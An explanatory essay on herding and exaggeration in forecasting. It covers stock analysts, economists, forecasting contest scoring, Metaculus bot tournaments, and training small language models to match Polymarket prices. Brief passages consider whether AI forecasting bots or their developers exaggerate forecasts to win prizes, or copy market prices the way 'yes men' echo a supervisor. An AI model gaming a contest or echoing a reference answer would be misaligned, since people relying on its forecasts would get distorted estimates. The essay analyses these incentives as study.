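Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, classified a forecast as bold if it was above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. If an analyst previously forecast $2.00 and the consensus is now $2.20, a new forecast of $2.10 counts as herding and one of $2.30 as bold. The labels depend only on where the forecast lies, not on what the analyst believes. An analyst who forecasts $2.10 because she believes it is therefore labeled as herding. One who believes $2.50 but forecasts $2.30 is labeled as bold, even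 though she is herding in the sense used here.

With those labels, Clement and Tse found that boldness was more common among analysts who had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for larger brokerage houses, and less common among those who covered many industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate. This doesn't show that bold analysts are honest, because an analyst with better evidence can exaggerate and still be both bolder and more accurate than an honest colleague. If the consensus has an average squared error of 1, an analyst whose evidence is three times as precise as the consensus should give it a weight of 0.75, for an error of 0.25. If she exaggerates and gives it 0.9, her error rises only to 0.28. An honest colleague whose evidence is a third as precise as the consensus gives it a weight of 0.25 and has an error of 0.75.

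By contrast, *Forecasting U.S. car sales and car registrations in Japan* reports that car-market forecasters scatter their forecasts away from the consensus, and that those who herd are more accurate than those who don't. Bold forecasters will be more accurate if boldness varies mainly because forecasters differ in knowledge, and less accurate if it varies mainly because they differ in how much they exaggerate.

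### Agreement without copying

Analysts of the same company are prone to spurious herding because they read the same accounts and follow the same news. (Language models trained on much the same text can likewise make the same mistakes independently.) An unforeseen shock, such as a factory fire just before year-end, can also make all the analysts' forecasts too high.

Guedj and Bouchaud, in a 2005 study cited in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2013), took forecasts that vary little and errors that vary a lot as a strong indication of herding. Marinovic and colleagues reply that honest forecasters will produce the same pattern whenever their private information is poor. Suppose each forecaster's evidence deserves a weight of only 0.1, with the rest going to what everybody already knows. Even if their evidence is independent, their honest forecasts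 will typically be about three times closer to the average forecast than to the outcome. Any evidence they share will bring their forecasts even closer to the average.

A consensus that reacts too little to news is no better as evidence of herding, because it can arise when every forecaster is honest. Suppose the earlier forecaster, who honestly predicted growth of 3 percent, halfway between the public's 2 and her own signal of 4, has a colleague with an equally reliable, independent signal of 4. Their average forecast is 3, but someone who could see both signals would forecast 3.33. The average is too low because each forecaster has separately counted the public expectation, and averaging the forecasts doesn't correct for that. Marinovic and colleagues show that an average of honest forecasts always leans too far towards what the public already believed.

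### On which side does the outcome fall?

*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) presents a test for herding that doesn't require knowing what information analysts share. The test relies on the fact that an honest forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, whatever the analyst knew when she made it, including the consensus. If she honestly forecasts earnings above the consensus, her forecast should still be too high only half the time.

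Suppose an analyst covers a company with a consensus earnings forecast of $1.00. She thinks earnings are equally likely to be anything from $0.90 to $1.30, so her honest estimate is $1.10. If she herds and forecasts $1.06, earnings will fall below her forecast 40 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if she exaggerates and forecasts $1.14. Earnings therefore tend to fall on the consensus side of an exaggerated forecast and on the side away from the consensus for a herding one.

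The statistician can test for herding and exaggeration without seeing the $1.10. She takes all the forecasts above the consensus and finds the share that turned out too high, then takes all those below it and finds the share that turned out too low. The average of the two shares is the test score, S. Honest forecasters score 0.5, herding forecasters score lower, and exaggerating forecasters score higher.

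Taking the average cancels out shocks that hit all companies. Suppose a second analyst covers another company, also with a consensus of $1.00, and expects earnings of anything from $0.70 to $1.10, so her honest estimate is $0.90. If a recession lowers both companies' earnings by four cents, the chance that the first analyst's honest forecast is too high rises by as much as the chance that the second's is too low falls.

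| | Forecasts above the consensus that are too high | Forecasts below the consensus that are too low | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ($1.10 and $0.90) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Herding ($1.06 and $0.94) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Exaggerating ($1.14 and $0.86) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Honest, earnings four cents lower | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Exaggerating, earnings four cents lower | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

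General optimism among analysts cancels out in the same way. Shared information pulls forecasts together, but each honest forecast is still as likely to be too high as too low, so the score stays at 0.5.

Bernhardt and colleagues studied quarterly earnings forecasts for US companies from 1989 to 2001. They conclude that analysts do not herd, and that they overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. They call such forecasts contrarian, but the term used here is exaggerated. Zitzewitz had reached the same conclusion in 2001 from regressions on US forecasts from 1993 to 1999, though Naujoks and colleagues point out that regression methods like his are open to the objection about shared information.

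Naujoks and colleagues applied the test to 77,279 annual earnings forecasts for German companies between 1994 and 2005. They calculated the consensus for each forecast from the other analysts' latest forecasts in the previous 90 days. Of the forecasts above the consensus, 61.7 percent were too high, and of those below it, 54.9 percent were too low. The average of these two shares, S, was 0.583, and it was above 0.5 in every year. In 1998, 83 percent of all forecasts were too high, which a simpler study might have attributed to herding. The two shares that year were 86.0 and 18.5 percent, giving an S of 0.523, so the analysts as a group were far too optimistic but exaggerated their differences from the consensus only slightly. Analysts also exaggerated these differences during the internet bubble when forecasting for companies on the Neuer Markt, the German exchange for young technology firms,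 although popular opinion held that they had simply followed one another.

A score of 0.583 could come from every analyst exaggerating a little, so it doesn't mean that 58 percent of the forecasts were exaggerated. If an analyst's uncertainty follows a bell curve, she will score 0.583 by going beyond her honest estimate by about a fifth of a standard deviation. That raises her average squared error by only about 4 percent, so even a weak reason to stand out could make exaggeration worthwhile.

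The test has several limits. It leaves out analysts who copy the consensus exactly, because their forecasts are neither above nor below it. The score can mislead when companies adjust their reported earnings to match the forecasts. It can also make analysts who stay too close to last year's earnings look as though they are herding, although Naujoks and colleagues found little sign of this in the German data. A high score doesn't distinguish analysts who exaggerate their disagreement with the consensus from those who privately agree with it but publish a contrarian forecast, because the outcome will usually fall on the consensus side of the forecast in both cases.

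The score also can't show why analysts overshoot. They may be trying to stand out from rivals, in which case they would probably overshoot more when more analysts cover the same company. This happened in Germany, where S rose from 0.564 for companies with at most 20 analysts to 0.610 for those with more than 45. But Naujoks and colleagues report that Bernhardt and colleagues found the opposite relation in the United States. Analysts may also be overconfident. An analyst who thinks her evidence is better than it is will overshoot even when she says exactly what she believes.

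### Economists who forecast growth

Forecasts of the whole economy show similar overshooting. Marinovic and colleagues studied 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* collected from professional forecasters at the end of each year between 1972 and 2004. They assumed that each forecast was a weighted average of a public expectation and a private signal, and calculated the weights from how much growth varied, how much the forecasts varied and how closely the two moved together. An honest forecaster should have given her private signal a weight of 0.13, but the weight in the data was 0.27. A forecaster whose signal was four points above the public expectation would have raised her forecast by about 1.1 points when her evidence justified only 0.5.

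They read this as a sign that forecasters' wish to be the most accurate, which contest theory predicts will lead to exaggeration, outweighed their wish for a safe reputation. Their method depends on strong assumptions. It treats growth in each of the 33 years as an independent draw around the same public expectation, so the estimated exaggeration would include any overreaction to public news that all the forecasters shared. Marinovic and colleagues add that the estimate could be too high if forecasters start from different beliefs about the economy, and that overconfidence would also fit the data.

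Anonymous forecasts can help test whether exaggeration is strategic, because they can't bring anyone credit or blame. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia publishes a survey of economists' forecasts without their names. If public attention drove forecasters to extremes, these forecasts should be closer together than forecasts published under economists' names. Marinovic and colleagues found that they were further apart. This is only weak evidence against a purely strategic explanation, because people in the industry say that forecasters often send the survey the same numbers they have already prepared for publication.

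Lobo tested forecasts of a monthly index of US manufacturing, using a method that allows for shared information and correlated errors, and found that they too lay beyond the consensus. Lobo suggests that this is because forecasters earn rewards for having the best forecast of the month as well as for general accuracy.

Economic forecasters also seem to become bolder with age. Marinovic and colleagues report that Lamont (2002) found that older and more established forecasters make more extreme and less accurate forecasts. If they strayed further from the consensus because they knew more, their forecasts should have been more accurate, as the bold forecasts in Clement and Tse's data were. The pattern by age fits models in which beginners stay close to the consensus, and is the opposite of Prendergast and Stole's model, in which the young are bold and the old are cautious.

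Lamont's result shows the same age pattern as the finding that young stock analysts stay near the consensus. The overshooting test doesn't confirm this pattern, since Naujoks and colleagues found no link between an analyst's experience and S in the German data. But their measure of experience was poor, because it counted analysts who changed employers as beginners again and averaged only 2.7 years.

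### Why the studies disagree

Some studies do find herding, and a few of them look at something other than earnings forecasts. Jegadeesh and Kim examined analysts' recommendations to buy, hold or sell shares in 5,714 companies between 1993 and 2005. According to *Analysts might herd but don't trample investors* (2011), an article from Emory University's business school, share prices moved more when an analyst's new recommendation went against the consensus than when it moved towards it. Jegadeesh and Kim infer that analysts herd and that investors know it. A recommendation that moves towards the consensus may be imitation, while one that moves away from it probably reflects information the analyst has. If investors allow for this, herding will mislead them less than one might fear.

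No announcement shows whether a "buy" recommendation was correct, as a company's results do for an earnings forecast, so Jegadeesh and Kim had to rely on how investors reacted. Those reactions depend on what investors believe about analysts, who might be more honest than investors think. A move towards the consensus may also surprise investors less simply because other analysts have already made the case for it.

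The form of the advice could also matter. An analyst who already says "buy" has little room to exaggerate, but can always add a few cents to an earnings forecast. Hong and Kubik note that earnings forecasts let analysts express their views more finely than recommendations do. But the form of the advice can't be the whole explanation, because analysts also seem to herd when they set price targets, which can be any figure. *Analyst herding* applied two new tests to analysts' price targets for UK shares from 2008 to 2020 and found herding across years and sectors, most clearly for shares that at least five analysts followed.

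Studies of earnings forecasts also disagree. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* uses the theoretical result that adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts if each forecaster wants to be near the others, and widens it if each wants to be different. Mergers between brokerage houses provide a natural experiment because they can reduce the number of analysts who follow a company for reasons unrelated to the company. The results point to an incentive to herd.

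Analysts can have an incentive to herd and still issue forecasts that overshoot. Suppose an analyst's evidence justifies $1.10 when the consensus is $1.00. She is overconfident and sincerely believes $1.20, but she is worried about her job and says $1.15. She is herding, yet the outcome will fall on the consensus side of her forecast more than half the time, so the Bernhardt test will classify her as exaggerating. A study of careers or mergers may detect the worry that moved her from $1.20 to $1.15, while the Bernhardt test detects the five cents by which her forecast still exceeds what her evidence justifies. Similarly, a penalty for boldness could restrain a young analyst who would otherwise exaggerate more to win a higher ranking.

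Analysts' incentives also change over their careers. Hong and Kubik describe an annual poll by the magazine *Institutional Investor*, in which money managers vote for the best analysts in each industry. The top three receive the title "All-American" and large rewards. A beginner who might lose her job has good reason to avoid mistakes that other analysts didn't make, while an established analyst competing for the title has more to gain from a correct forecast that others missed. The average for a sample may therefore depend on its mix of beginners and established analysts.

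Experiments can separate at least some of these influences. *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* reports randomized experiments on Estimize, a website where professional analysts, people from other industries and students forecast company earnings. The full study covers 1,773 users, about a third of them financial analysts. Randomly varying what forecasters can see of other people's forecasts removes the problem of shared news, because those who see less still have the same company reports and headlines. If their forecasts are further apart, seeing other people's forecasts must have drawn the rest together. The forecasters might still have changed their minds sincerely, as Claire did in the informational cascade. To find out whether they were holding back what they believed, one would also need to check whether the outcomes fell above or below their forecasts, or ask them privately under a proper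 scoring rule.

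## Forecasting contests among people and AI systems

When only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, every contestant has a reason to stand apart from the others. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three forecasters who all know that a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If all three honestly forecast 0.5, they tie, and each has a one-in-three chance of the prize. If one of them forecasts 0.49 instead, she wins almost half the time, because she alone is closest whenever the outcome is below 0.495. Her forecast is contrarian, since she has no evidence for a low outcome, while forecasters who do have evidence of their own exaggerate it.

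### Close to the truth, far from the rivals

Ottaviani and Sørensen model this in the half of their article on professional forecasting that deals with contests. Each forecaster combines a public expectation with a private signal, as in their model of reputation, and all the signals are equally precise. Everyone forecasts at once, and whoever comes closest to the outcome wins. The number of contestants is so large that somebody is always exactly right, so a forecaster wins only if she is exactly right too, and she then shares the prize with everyone who gave the same forecast. Her expected prize from a forecast c is therefore proportional to

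(chance that the outcome is c) / (number of rivals who will have said c if the outcome is c).

In the earlier example, the public expects growth of 2 percent, the forecaster's signal is 4, and she considers the two equally reliable, so her honest estimate is 3. The table shows how she fares with different forecasts if all her rivals are honest and the public expectation and the signals each have a standard error of one percentage point. Everything is measured relative to the honest forecast.

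| Forecast | Chance of being right | Rivals sharing the prize | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 1.65 | 0.22 |
| 3 (honest) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 1.46 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.22 | **1.65** |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

A bell curve is flat at its peak, so moving her forecast slightly away from 3 hardly changes her chance of being right. But the move immediately leaves her with fewer rivals, because they all give some weight to the public expectation and few end up far from it. If her rivals forecast honestly, her best forecast is 4, which is her raw signal with no weight given to the public expectation.

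Her rivals will reason the same way, and as they spread out she gains less by moving. If τ is the precision of a signal and ν that of the public expectation, an honest forecaster gives her signal a weight of τ/(τ + ν). In equilibrium the contestants give it

C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν,

which is always larger. With equal precisions the weight is 0.62 instead of 0.5, so our forecaster says 3.24. (With the same signal, a forecaster protecting her reputation before a trusting evaluator said 2.5.) An earlier version of the article reports simulations in which this result, derived for an infinite number of contestants, is a good approximation when there are merely many.

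For the economists in the *Business Week* survey, the formula gives a weight of 0.32. Their estimated weight is 0.27, which is closer to 0.32 than to the 0.13 expected from honest forecasting.

This exaggeration does little damage. In the example, it raises the average squared error of a single forecast from 0.50 to 0.53, and a reader who understands the contest can recover the signal of 4 from the forecast of 3.24. It even improves a simple average of many forecasts, reducing the squared error from 0.25 to 0.15, because averaging honest forecasts gives the public expectation too much weight. Witkowski and colleagues cite a similar 2013 result by Lichtendahl and co-authors, but reply that better ways of combining forecasts exist and can make use of honest reports.

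The distortion depends on the public expectation, which keeps rivals' forecasts close together. Without a public expectation, it is an equilibrium for everyone to report honestly. If forecasters have a public expectation but no private signals, they choose their forecasts at random, with a spread that matches the public's uncertainty, so their disagreement contains no information.

### Probabilities and the number of questions

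Most contests that include AI systems ask for probabilities. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), whose model Witkowski and colleagues describe, studied two forecasters who predict a single event and care partly about a proper score and partly about a bonus for beating the other. Both typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 0.8 and her rival says 0.9. Reporting 0.91 instead of 0.8 raises her chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8 and worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.012, so a bonus worth slightly more than 0.02 on the same scale is enough to make her exaggerate.

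The same thing happens when a contest has many questions and the best total score wins, which *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) describes as the most popular rule. But more questions make exaggeration riskier. Suppose ten forecasters all correctly believe that each of a series of independent events has a 0.7 chance. If they all report 0.7, they tie, and each has a 10 percent chance of the prize. If one says 0.8 every time, she has the best total Brier score about 38 percent of the time with ten questions, 12 percent with a hundred and 2.5 percent with three hundred. Her expected loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the effect of luck on her score grows only with the square root of that number. Even with three hundred questions, she could win about a third of the time by saying 0.72. Forecasters in a long contest therefore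 still have a reason to exaggerate, but by less. *Incentive problems with current forecasting competitions* (2020) likewise associates the problem with tournaments that have few questions and prizes only for the top places.

Kaggle, a company that hosts data-science competitions, runs an annual contest to predict US college basketball results with statistical models. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues point out that this hurts the organizer, both because contestants aim to win instead of to be accurate and because they put their effort into studying one another.

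### The peer score

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for people and for AI systems. Its main tournament measure is the peer score. As Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains, this is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100:

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln q over the other forecasters),

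where p is the probability she gave to what actually happened and the q's are the probabilities the others gave to it. On any one question, the peer scores of all the participants add up to zero.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7, and two others report 0.5 and 0.6. If she reports 0.7, her peer score is about +25 if the event happens and −40 if it doesn't, for an expected score of +5.2. Reporting 0.8 would lower the expected score to +2.4, and reporting 0.6 would lower it to +3.0. Her report doesn't affect the baseline, which is the others' average, so she gets the highest expected peer score by reporting what she believes.

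In a live tournament, a forecaster has some influence over the baseline. Her forecast feeds into the Community Prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and her rivals can revise their own forecasts after seeing that median. Since she gains when they do badly, she has a reason to withhold what she knows. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) criticised Metaculus tournaments for this incentive under an earlier prize rule.

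The peer score can also reward copying. The Community Prediction is more accurate than most of its contributors, so its peer score tends to be positive, and anyone who repeats it will do fairly well. Copying may be honest, since the crowd's forecast may be the best estimate the forecaster has, but it adds no new information. Metaculus therefore hides the Community Prediction at the start of many tournament questions and sometimes gives extra weight to forecasts made in that period.

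### What the prize adds

Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament forecasters by the sum of their peer scores. It divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative sum gets nothing. In *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores*, Sylvain gives the example of a $1,000 pool, where totals of 1,200, 600 and 300 earn $762, $190 and $48.

Squaring makes luck valuable. The expected square of a total equals the square of the expected total plus its variance, so a forecaster can earn more by making her score less predictable, even at some cost to its average. Let p be her belief and T her expected total for the tournament, and let d be the gap between her peer score on a question if the event happens and her score if it doesn't. Provided that her total is sure to be positive and that she has too many rivals to affect the size of the pool's shares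 much, her best report is

x = p + p(1 − p) × d / T.

The more she disagrees with the others, the larger d is, so she exaggerates in the direction of her disagreement. If she believes 0.7 and everyone else says 0.5, her best report is 0.79 when she expects a total of about 300, and 0.72 when she expects 1,200. A good forecaster's total grows with the number of questions, so the formula supports the statement in the *Scores FAQ* that the method is "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Metaculus usually gives less weight to questions that are closely correlated with one another. The FAQ's statement doesn't apply to a forecaster who expects a total near or below zero, because her prize can't fall below zero and she therefore has good reason to gamble.

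Prizes directly proportional to the total score would remove the reward for variance, at least for anyone certain to finish above zero. Metaculus considered them but found that they spread the money too thinly. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* compares the options on past tournaments and reports that squaring gives the winner an average of 21 percent of the pool and the top ten 73 percent. Under the older rule, the winner took 41 percent. A forecaster who cares more about finishing first than about the money has the stronger incentives of a winner-take-all contest, whatever the prize formula.

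### How AI systems have done

FutureEval is Metaculus's series of tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to research and answer forecasting questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, competing for $50,000. To compare them with people, Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the same questions. It chose the ten bots that had done best on the remaining questions, then combined the bots' forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' into another, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

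The teams' head-to-head score works like a peer score with two contestants. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team trailed by 20 points per question, meaning the Pros had typically given about 22 percent more probability to the actual outcome. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) finds neither 2026 gap statistically significant. Individual Pros still have an edge. They took the top four places and six of the top ten in a combined summer ranking, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help, and a team of all 274 summer bots trailed the Pros by 12 points.

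Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, the platform's most popular tournament for people, but they can't win prizes. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the best places for bots that Metaculus itself runs with a simple standard prompt as 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. These ranks somewhat overstate the bots' performance, because most entrants skip many of the questions and so collect few points. Among people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions in summer 2025, the Metaculus bot placed 37th of 51.

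Specialized systems have done much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a system from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. It also reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup, which was still under way. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he cautions that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

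### Do the bots exaggerate or copy?

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether bots in these tournaments, or the developers who tune them, make forecasts more extreme than their actual estimates in order to win. Landgraf shows that a developer can do this, but he was tuning a statistical model for a contest with prizes for the top five. The Metaculus prize rule gives successful bots very little incentive to exaggerate. GreeneiBot2 won the spring tournament with 5,442 points. Under the squared rule, a bot with that total would do best to report 0.703 instead of 0.7 on the question above.

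The bots' known design features suggest that they were, if anything, cautious. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots states that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo, and the best open-source bot of the spring takes the median of several models' forecasts, which limits the effect of extreme ones. Metaculus also reports that the Pros outscored the bot team on 64 percent of the spring questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This pattern suggests that the Pros were bolder, since under a logarithmic score the bolder side can be expected to have frequent small wins and occasional heavy losses. It is weak evidence, because the Pros may have been bolder as a result of knowing more, and the bot team's median would have hidden any single bot's overly bold forecasts.

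De Neufville says that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning, but as with the stock analysts, the overconfidence may be sincere. A better test would compare the settings a developer uses in a tournament with those used for a paying client who wants accuracy.

Exaggerated forecasts could become more common without anyone intending it. Suppose 173 bots have the same expected total score, but the scores of about half of them vary twice as much as those of the rest. A bot from the more variable group will finish first more than 99 percent of the time. A developer who copies the settings of last season's winner may therefore copy its exaggeration as well as its skill.

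Better evidence of copying comes from outside the tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced in July 2026 that the best models had probably caught up with elite human forecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, and cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no worse than the market and wrote in one rationale that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the matter, but the correlation is striking.

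Neither case shows herding, because an honest system with little to add to a good market price would also stay close to it. In FutureEval, Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't be narrowing the gap by copying the Pros. Bots that search the news may still come across market prices or other people's forecasts.

### Drawing lots for the prize

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do exactly as well as the honest one.

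Their remedy is a lottery. Give each forecaster a score R between 0 and 1 from a strictly proper rule, such as one minus the squared error. With n forecasters, each wins the prize with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (R − average R of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and always add up to one. The expression in brackets is a peer score with a different scoring rule inside, and the lottery turns it into a chance of winning. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores would also produce valid probabilities, but a forecaster would then gain by leaning towards the less likely outcome, because the sum differs between outcomes.

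In the earlier example, a forecaster believes 0.8 and faces a rival at 0.9. Under the lottery, she reckons that an honest report gives her a 50.5 percent chance of the prize, while saying 0.91 gives her 49.9 percent. She doesn't have to guess what her rival will say, because honesty is best whatever he reports, even if she thinks he knows more than she does. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter either, because with a single prize she can only want a better chance of winning it.

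The most accurate forecaster is always more likely to win than anyone else, but not by much. With n forecasters, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so among the 173 bots in the spring tournament, even a perfect forecaster against hopeless rivals would win at most 1.2 percent of the time. For two forecasters and one event, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other contest that rewards honest forecasts can favour the better forecaster more strongly without favouring the worse one in some other case. The method also cannot use scores without a lower limit, such as the plain logarithmic score. Metaculus could still use a rescaled logarithmic score because it already keeps yes-or-no forecasts between 0.1 and 99.9 percent, but the rescaling would make the forecasters' chances of winning even more equal.

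For tournaments with many questions, they propose holding a separate lottery on each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. This version keeps forecasters honest only if neither the outcome of one question nor their rivals' forecasts on it would change their beliefs about another.

The lottery method also needs many questions. Suppose every event has a 0.7 chance, one forecaster always says 0.7 and her only rival always says 0.5. She wins each lottery with probability 0.52. After 300 questions she has about a 76 percent chance of winning the prize, and raising that to 95 percent takes about 1,700 questions. Comparing total Brier scores would almost always identify her as the better forecaster after 300. Contestants are most tempted to exaggerate when there are few questions, and an organizer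 can then get honest forecasts only by letting chance largely decide who wins. *Incentive problems with current forecasting competitions*, which also suggests lottery prizes, warns that if the payout is too flat, contestants will have little reason to work hard on their forecasts.

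## AI forecasters trained to match the market price

An employer often has to pay for advice long before anyone knows whether it was good, so she can only judge it against another estimate, such as her own. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that this gives workers a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion. The employer offers the reward to motivate effort, but because she can only base it on this comparison, it also encourages conformity. Some developers now train AI forecasters in a similar way, rewarding them for matching a market price instead of a supervisor's opinion.

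### Guessing what the boss thinks

In the model in *Information Sharing and Incentives in Organizations* (de Bettignies and Zabojnik, 2013), a worker is rewarded when his report is close enough to the manager's own estimate. Suppose the manager wants to know how many units of a new product will sell. The worker estimates from his research that 100 will sell, and he has heard that the manager privately expects about 80. The worker's research has an error variance of 100, so it is typically off by about 10. The manager's estimate has an error variance of 200, and what the worker has heard about that estimate adds another 100. The errors are independent and normally distributed, and nobody has any other information.

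The rumour is some evidence about sales because it reflects the manager's opinion, which is itself evidence. But its error variance as an estimate of sales is 300, three times that of his research. Its weight should therefore be only 1/4, which makes his honest estimate 95.

To earn the reward, he has to predict the manager's estimate instead of the sales. For that purpose the rumour is the better guide, with an error variance of 100, while his research now has one of 300 (its own 100 plus the manager's 200). He therefore gives the rumour a weight of 3/4 and reports 85. In general, if the error variances are a for his research, b for the manager's estimate and c for what he has heard about it, then

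honest weight on the rumour = a / (a + b + c),

weight that best matches the manager = (a + b) / (a + b + c).

The difference between the two is b/(a + b + c), which is zero if the manager is always right and shrinks towards zero as c grows. A worker who has no idea what the manager thinks can do no better than report his own findings, however unreliable the manager is. Noise in the reference answer therefore distorts the advice only if the advisor can partly predict that noise.

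The manager can only partly correct for the worker's flattery. She knows her own estimate and can subtract its influence from his report, but the errors in the rumour remain, and they are large when the report relies heavily on the rumour. If she combines what she can recover of his research with her own estimate, her final error variance is 167, compared with 71 if his report were honest and 200 if she had no worker.

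The worker also has a reason to spend time finding out what the manager thinks. *Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that this effort is wasted from the manager's point of view, and that she should hide her opinion for as long as possible. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty.

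### A price as the correct answer

On a prediction market such as Polymarket, people trade shares that pay a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 0.7. In the 2025 Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, the computer scientist Amit Levy (not the economist who modelled anti-herding) used such prices to train small language models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Levy took the 512 yes-or-no questions with the highest trading volume on Polymarket, had another AI system summarize the relevant news, and trained the models with GRPO to give the current price as their answer. This answer key is itself an estimate, much like the majority vote that some developers use for maths problems.

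The main reason for using prices is that a single outcome is a noisy training signal. Levy gives the example of predicting whether a fair die will land on six. The right answer is 1/6, but the outcome is always yes or no, so some other answer always earns the highest reward on that roll. Or suppose a model gives two answers, 0.5 and 0.7, about an event whose true chance is 0.5. The answer of 0.7 scores higher whenever the event happens, so half the time training reinforces the worse answer. If the model is scored against an accurate price of 0.5, the better answer always scores higher. Subtracting a baseline can't remove this noise, because the outcome changes which of the two answers scores higher.

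Training on prices also saves time, because a developer can use questions that are still open. Nobody knows how these questions will resolve, so neither the model's original training data nor the news summaries can contain the answers.

Levy used a simulation to measure how much noisy outcomes impair training. The smallest model was trained in three ways on school arithmetic problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75. In the first, the reward depended on how close the model came to the right answer. In the second, the right answer was treated as a percentage chance and the target was drawn at random, so a problem with the answer 60 had a 60 percent chance of a target of 100 and otherwise a target of 0. In the third, the reward depended only on using the correct format. The model solved about 75 percent of the problems after training on the right answers, about 67.5 percent with the format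 reward alone, and about 65 percent with random outcomes, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs. On average, training on random outcomes worked no better than training without any information about the answers.

The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of prices, for two reasons. First, it compares random outcomes with exact probabilities, but market prices can be wrong. Second, the experiments used standard GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards, as Levy acknowledges in a note added in October 2026. This division pushed forecasts to extremes in Bereket and Leskovec's toy model. It does less harm when the target is a fixed price, because the same answer to a question then always earns the same reward. Levy regrets not removing the division and says that keeping it weakens the thesis's results on training with outcomes.

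One of those results came from training models on real questions that had already been settled. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles but ended up answering 50 percent to every question. Levy blames noise in the outcomes for this and for the weaker results of another group that, in the same year, trained a forecaster on outcomes.

### Success by the same yardstick

Levy's reward was the negative cross-entropy between the model's answer and the price. If the model answers x and the price is m, the reward is

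m ln x + (1 − m) ln(1 − x),

which is the logarithmic score the model could expect if the price were the true probability. Higher is better, and for any given price the best answer is the price itself. Levy used the same measure to judge the trained models, on the last 128 questions of the single training pass, none of which the models had answered before.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
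| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not trained on prices | −0.62 | |

All three Qwen models overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model from 2024. After training, size made no consistent difference, and Levy suggests that the short news summaries had become the bottleneck. Longer summaries helped Claude more than they helped the small models.

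The trained models came closer to Polymarket prices than Claude did, but this doesn't necessarily mean they forecast better. Nobody had trained Claude to match those prices. A forecaster who answers 50 percent to every question scores −0.69 on this measure. Claude scored only slightly better, and the untrained Qwen models scored much worse. Much of the improvement from training may have come from learning what Polymarket prices usually look like. If the average price were 0.10, for example, a forecaster who answered 10 percent every time would score −0.33 without reading the questions.

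The Qwen models had room for that kind of improvement. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on settled Polymarket questions, without further training or access to news. Its Brier score was 0.234, worse than the 0.216 it would have scored by always answering with the overall share of questions that ended in "yes".

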